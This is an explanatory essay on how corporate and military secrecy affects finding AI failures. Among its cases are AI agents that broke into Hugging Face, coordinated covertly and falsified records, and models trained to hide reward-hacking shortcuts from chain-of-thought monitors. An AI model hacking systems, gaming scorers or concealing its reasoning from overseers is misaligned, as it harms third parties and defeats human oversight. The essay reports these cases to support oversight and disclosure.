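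The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is probably the fairer figure.

Comparison models trained on secure code behaved normally. So did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intent behind it seemed to matter.

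The group found a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model, where others could study it without OpenAI's permission. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later research showing that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips had the same effect in three families of open-weight models, and that a very small addition to the weights could cause it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment was broad but uneven. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which researchers cannot see through a chat window, helped to predict which questions would later draw bad answers.

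Secrecy did not delay this discovery much. OpenAI's staff or any customer with access to the fine-tuning service could have run the experiment earlier, but apparently nobody had thought of it. Betley's group came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Secrecy did prevent the group from looking inside GPT-4o to see what had changed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did so for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found patterns of activity linked to the bad behavior.

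### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, so outside researchers could not test it beforehand.

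OpenAI had some warning before July, when agents it had meant to isolate from one another used an improvised message board to coordinate their attack. Its own report says that a team noticed an agent using such a board around May 26, and that on June 27 staff linked the board to a different security incident.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13 and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on July 21.

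OpenAI therefore withheld the cause from the public for about a day. The longer delay was inside the company, where some employees knew about the message board but the people running the test did not know what their agents were doing. This is closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy than to anything 3M did. The public learned of the attack quickly because the victim was another company, much as it had learned of Bravo's fallout when the *Lucky Dragon* carried the ash into a Japanese port. The agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own computers, which outsiders had no way to notice.

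OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

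The investigation corrected the usual explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported, based on OpenAI's early account, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would reject them as cheating, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A developer that accepted the first explanation might have guarded the answers better without addressing the agents' actual motive.

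OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or the company's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

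The evidence had weaknesses as well. There was too much of it for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI models that they called unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records. The investigators also could not question the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the word "independent" in the title of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One pointed out that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted investigators to have the powers of the board that investigates American plane crashes. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting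 investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by its conclusions. The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so the company evidently did not dictate the findings. The investigation's narrow scope was a more serious restriction, because it left OpenAI to explain why its own monitoring had failed.

OpenAI admitted in its report that the monitoring was inadequate and that early signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini notes that the report omitted the instructions the agents had received. According to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, it also included almost none of the agents' reasoning in their own words. In October 2026, METR reported that a later review had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. METR wants every developer to log such incidents, and wants independent researchers to investigate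 the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation.

### What only insiders could find

Outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack because it reached another company's servers, but a mistake in training may show up only in the developer's own records. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such mistake at Google. The company had set a penalty to discourage a model from taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly), and accidentally applied it to the model's chain of thought as well.

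Training with the penalty taught the model to leave evidence of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, which is where people check for such behavior. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An engineer who looked only at the first number would have thought the penalty was working. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

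Even if Google had not published this, other researchers would have known that the effect was possible. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that a model they deliberately penalized for writing about its plans to cheat learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. University researchers could look for the same effect in open-weight models.

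Outside researchers could not have discovered that it had happened by accident at Google, or how large it was there. They would have needed to know about the misplaced penalty and to compare what the model did with what it wrote, with and without the penalty. A customer who caught a finished model taking a shortcut it did not mention could not have traced the behavior to its training. Without Google's account, people would probably have thought that the danger arose only in laboratory experiments and that careful companies avoided it.

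Anthropic has disclosed a related error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's statement that it had exposed about 8 percent of one model's chains of thought to the system that assigned rewards. Training could therefore have changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. The error also affected two earlier models, and a smaller error of the same kind had already affected one of them. Anthropic's staff had all the records but did not notice the error for a long time.

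Redwood's criticism is reasonable, but Redwood could make it only because Anthropic had reported its own mistakes. A developer that stays silent avoids such criticism, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made no mistakes, missed them or hid them. Google's disclosure supported a policy the company was already defending. Companies would find it harder to publish a finding that made a profitable product look unsafe, as the history of PFAS suggests.

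### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also reveal a company's failures, because they talk to evaluators, regulators and colleagues elsewhere. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

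The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

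Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets needs rules about what staff may tell them, and employees can break those rules with good intentions. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its vagueness may lead employees who don't know where the three went wrong to tell evaluators as little as possible. Richard Purdy described a similar effect at 3M when staff feared that a court might read their emails.

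### Laws on reporting, audits and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send summaries to the office of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The incident reports and risk summaries are not public, though the office will publish anonymized summaries of incidents each year.

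The law forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections may not cover an employee who spoke to METR, because it is a private organization.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report a critical incident within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section of its own. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises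 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. They promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Their detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get a summary.

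The incident rules probably would not have revealed Google's finding. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A misplaced penalty that an engineer finds and corrects would probably not qualify. An auditor with access to the training records might find such a penalty, if the audit extends that far.

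A reporting deadline also has no effect until somebody notices the incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As with the chemical companies, a duty to report may discourage a developer from looking too closely. Audits are more promising because they make someone other than the developer responsible for looking.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* argues that companies increasingly give information to officials in confidence under new laws and voluntary commitments, and that this can't replace publication. Confidential reports are useful to a regulator with the staff to understand them and the power to act, but they do little for an independent researcher who might recognize a problem the regulator has missed.

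### The companies' reasons for secrecy

The risk of theft is the strongest reason for guarding a model's weights. A company cannot get stolen weights back, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it without supervision. But this risk does not justify secrecy about test results or rule out inspections, since METR's investigators read the records of an unreleased model on OpenAI's premises without taking its weights away. OpenAI had stronger grounds for locking up the prototype that led the attack, but doing so also prevented the experiments that might have explained its behavior.

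Misuse is a reason to limit what customers and the public can do with a model. Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on a few thousand examples can make it worse in ways its developer never tested, and a developer that has released the weights can't stop anyone from trying. Publishing exactly how someone defeated a safeguard may help others repeat it. A failure rate or the cause of a training error is much less useful to an attacker. Other developers can learn about a danger from the 36.4 percent in Google's account, but the figure is almost useless to a criminal.

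Competition explains much of the remaining secrecy. Details of training data, computing power and reasoning can show a rival how to build a similar model, and OpenAI withheld some figures and quotations from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. IBM, which scored 95, discloses nearly everything on the Index and remains in business, but it has less to lose because it does not compete to build the most capable models. A better argument for disclosure is that a commercially valuable fact often also concerns a public danger, as did the identity of the chemicals that 3M called proprietary.

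Competition also discourages a company from being the only one to admit a failure, because it is embarrassed while its rivals learn from the failure. A law requiring the same disclosures from every large developer would remove that disadvantage, but it could not make them all look for failures equally thoroughly.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Anyone can question a released AI model, whereas outsiders could not test a nuclear bomb. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years, and many of them will notice an obvious fault. In April 2025, users complained within days that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company had released the update anyway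 because the test scores and trial users' reactions were good.

Researchers can also reproduce many AI failures on open-weight models, as they did with emergent misalignment. The physicists who might have corrected Bethe's theory of the electromagnetic pulse had no such substitute for the secret measurements. But outsiders have to start again with each AI release, because a new model may have faults that its predecessor lacked, whereas fallout behaves much the same from one decade to the next.

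A billion users are less likely to notice harms that are gradual or hard to trace to their cause. Families in Utah could not tell that their milk contained iodine-131. If a model slightly worsens many people's judgment, no single user is likely to notice. AI companies have usage records that might reveal such an effect, but these records are among the things they disclose least.

Nuclear secrecy is a much closer comparison for models that a company uses only internally or that a government runs on secret networks. The public can't query these models, and an open-weight substitute may lack the abilities that make them dangerous. OpenAI's prototype was such a model, and the public heard of it only after its agents had broken into another company.

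## Classified AI programs: who can look for failures

The US military runs commercial AI models on secret networks, where even the company that built a model may not see how people use it. Outside researchers can often study a related public model, but not how the military's model performs on classified tasks. Most of the public record comes from press releases, audits and one lawsuit. It has more information about contracts and staffing than about how well the models perform, so any account of hidden failures on these networks must rely partly on inference.

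### What runs on the secret networks

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials did not disclose the value of the contracts or which models would be deployed first.

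Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work. The military also uses AI for much more than answering questions. Pentagon officials counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One of them, Maven, picks out objects in images and video for analysts to examine.

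The duty to test these systems comes largely from policies that officials can waive. The White House budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies require testing before an agency uses AI for high-stakes decisions, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant exceptions, and the rules do not cover national security systems. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic testing and a review by senior officials, though the deputy secretary could waive the review for an urgent military need. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to speed and let officials waive requirements not set by statute. In it, he judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

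The Pentagon has its own safety policy, called Responsible AI, but few people to carry it out. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO about problems in those months that working together would have helped solve. The council's managers attributed the gap in meetings to other priorities, not secrecy.

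GAO also asked about ten uses of AI. In four, respondents said no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These ten selected cases cannot represent all 378, but they show that monitoring can be uncertain even when auditors are free to ask about it.

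### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides stated their views publicly during the negotiations, and Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, later quoted their emails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth maintained that no supplier should have a veto over the military. In January he had ordered "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts.

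Amodei publicly refused on February 26, 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Fortune (2026). In a memo to staff that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just won the business.

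Hegseth used two laws, and the courts split. On August 27 Judge Lin struck down the designation under the narrower law and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. His main evidence was that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for two years and acted only when the talks failed (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)).

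The majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings conflict mainly over the government's motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the broader law also required deceit, and that a contractor openly enforcing its terms was not a saboteur. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. The designation remains in effect until the court acts.

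The Pentagon had a real concern, because a commander needs to know that a model will not refuse a lawful order in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, says Anthropic proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions, which would hardly work in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could have bought from another company (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The government also weakened its case by exploring how to adopt Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while defending the designation, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out.

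Michael objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. This was one of his lesser complaints, but it may matter most for oversight. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted the model's ability or had moral objections, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object. But asking how a product performed is an ordinary way for a manufacturer to discover its faults. Other suppliers may now infer that they could lose a contract by asking such questions. The Pentagon could insist that suppliers allow every lawful use and still tell them when their models fail.

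### What a developer can see

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, but Judge Lin found no evidence that it could. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The contract banned certain uses, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the ban.

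A deployed model also doesn't change unless Anthropic trains a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone may use it. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. By August the government had largely abandoned its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's power to shape each new version, since the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

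This arrangement protects military secrets and keeps the company from interfering, but it splits the evidence of a failure between the Pentagon, which can see what went wrong, and Anthropic, which has the training records that might explain why. Google had both the training records and the model's behavior, which is how it discovered that a misplaced penalty had taught a model to hide its shortcuts. On a secret network, someone would have to notice the fault, decide to report it and find a person at the company with the right clearance. Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance and responds to Pentagon feedback, so a channel exists, but the public does not know how much information passes through it.

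One unclassified case involved a failure that was easy to notice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic heard about the refusals and arranged a remedy. Users can see when a model refuses a prompt, but they may not notice when an intelligence summary leaves out an important report. The lawsuit revealed only Anthropic's arrangements, and other suppliers may see more or less than Anthropic does.

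### Proposals for a national project

Private companies build these models and supply them to the government. Some people want the government to lead development too. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. It specifically suggested long-term contracts for AI companies and priority in getting supplies. The recommendation included no plan for testing the result and no call for secrecy.

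Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for secrecy in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work by about 2027 or 2028 and to move the leading researchers into a secure facility. He argued that this would be good for safety, because if China could steal the weights and methods, the United States would lose its lead, and with it the months that researchers could otherwise spend learning to control a dangerous system. He also trusted a government chain of command more than startup executives.

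Aschenbrenner is right that a stolen model cannot be taken back, but a lead helps safety only if the people in charge use it to improve safety. The Drell panel found that the nuclear weapons program had put new weapons ahead of known safety improvements for years, even though the Soviet Union could not have exploited a safer explosive.

Soon after the commission's report, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued against a race in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finished. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the system, and the winner would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy. They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which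 each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it doubts the other, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

The central question is whether each country could verify the other's restraint. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable, while Aschenbrenner expects China to race regardless. A secret project would probably make verification harder, because a rival could not tell whether the project had stopped. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang likewise argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that an American crash program would provoke countermeasures.

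Supporters of secret safety research can point to Los Alamos, where scientists talked freely with one another and correctly calculated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Cleared researchers could also discuss a dangerous AI ability in detail without teaching it to anyone else. But a small outside group discovered emergent misalignment by paying to train a model that OpenAI offered to customers. If all the advanced models had been inside a secure facility, the group could have tested only weaker ones. A secret project would also exclude some of the people best able to find its mistakes, because many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a clearance.

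### Who could examine a secret system

Several bodies could in principle look for failures without publishing secrets:

| Body | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Companies' models, usually by agreement | No general right to enter a classified program |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Models on secure computers, using secret knowledge | They use AI themselves and work for the same government |
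| Pentagon test office | Weapons and major systems in realistic conditions | Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025 |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records and staff | The defense secretary can stop some inquiries on security grounds |
| Congress and GAO | Budgets, contracts and staffing, and secret programs through cleared staff | Little capacity to test models themselves |
| Independent cleared panel | Whatever its sponsor opens to it | Usually temporary, with no power to order changes |

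The US institute, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with defense and intelligence agencies on national security tests since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and can employ people with security clearances. Both mostly examine models that companies plan to release, and neither has an obvious reason to learn how a military unit has connected a model to the unit's data.

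Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, ran the best-known tests under clearance. Starting in 2024, the agency's specialists tested Claude in a classified setting for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic could not have done this alone, because judging the answers requires information that most of its staff cannot legally see. In August 2025 they announced a program that sorts conversations on nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the program was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

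In this case, secrecy was no obstacle because the experts who held the secrets tested the model themselves. But outsiders cannot check the classified part of the work, and the agency was looking for one danger in a public product, not for faults in the government's own systems. The cooperation was also fragile. According to Judge Lin, after Trump's order the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether those orders covered the nuclear-risk tests.

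GAO's reports show what an auditor can learn without examining a model directly. Besides its study of Responsible AI, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department and three other agencies. According to Biometric Update, the six main difficulties it found included early testing and continuous evaluation. The federal disaster agency could not share some AI results with its partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. A military buyer could make the same mistake with test results, and proprietary secrecy would then prevent cleared colleagues from seeing them.

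An employee who finds a fault in a classified AI program has fewer ways to report it than one at an ordinary AI company. Since 1998, intelligence staff and contractors have been able to take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, but giving classified details to an outside evaluator such as METR could be a crime. The committees can act on what they hear, but few of their members or staff could judge whether a strange result came from bad data, a bad prompt or the model's training.

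### Which historical failures could recur

No well-documented public case shows a classified AI program concealing a serious failure, so applying this history to them is inference. The failure most likely to recur is the one at Oak Ridge, where the people handling the uranium did not know the physics and the physicists did not know about the storage rooms. The Pentagon and its suppliers already divide knowledge of AI models in much the same way. Two agencies could also find the same fault in one model without either learning that the other had found it, because their staff lack a need to know about each other's work. Air Force officials told GAO that they had trouble getting even good practices from the rest of the Defense Department.

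Bethe's theory of the electromagnetic pulse went unchallenged for years because secrecy excluded critics. Classified AI programs now have this problem only in part. Outside researchers can test the public models that resemble the secret ones and publish results that the Pentagon can read. But they cannot reproduce a fault that depends on classified data or on a special version such as Claude Gov. A government project with no public counterpart would lose almost all of this protection, and its scientists would have to depend on whatever internal critics its managers allowed.

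Nobody was responsible for asking about smoke from burning cities, and military AI could easily have the same problem. A program manager has to show that a model performs its task, and a security officer has to show that it doesn't leak secrets. Neither has to check whether thousands of analysts are gradually adopting the same mistaken judgment. The unfilled positions in the Responsible AI office make such an oversight more likely, but filling them could help without declassifying anything.

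Officials could also hide a failure in order to protect a program, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the Utah sheep. The rules forbid classifying information to conceal errors, but an official who wants to hide one can usually find a security reason as well. The files on PFAS came out because injured people sued and won access to a company's records. Someone harmed by a secret AI system might never learn that AI was involved, and even if they sued, the government could refuse to produce the evidence.

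Accidents would probably do less to expose failures in classified AI programs than they did in 1954, when fallout reached a fishing boat, or in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached another company's computers. In both cases, the victims discovered what the programs had not disclosed. A secret network with no internet connection makes such escapes less likely, which is one of its main safety advantages. It also means that if a model there gives bad advice, the first outsiders to notice may be the people affected by a decision based on it, and they would have no way to tell where the mistake began.
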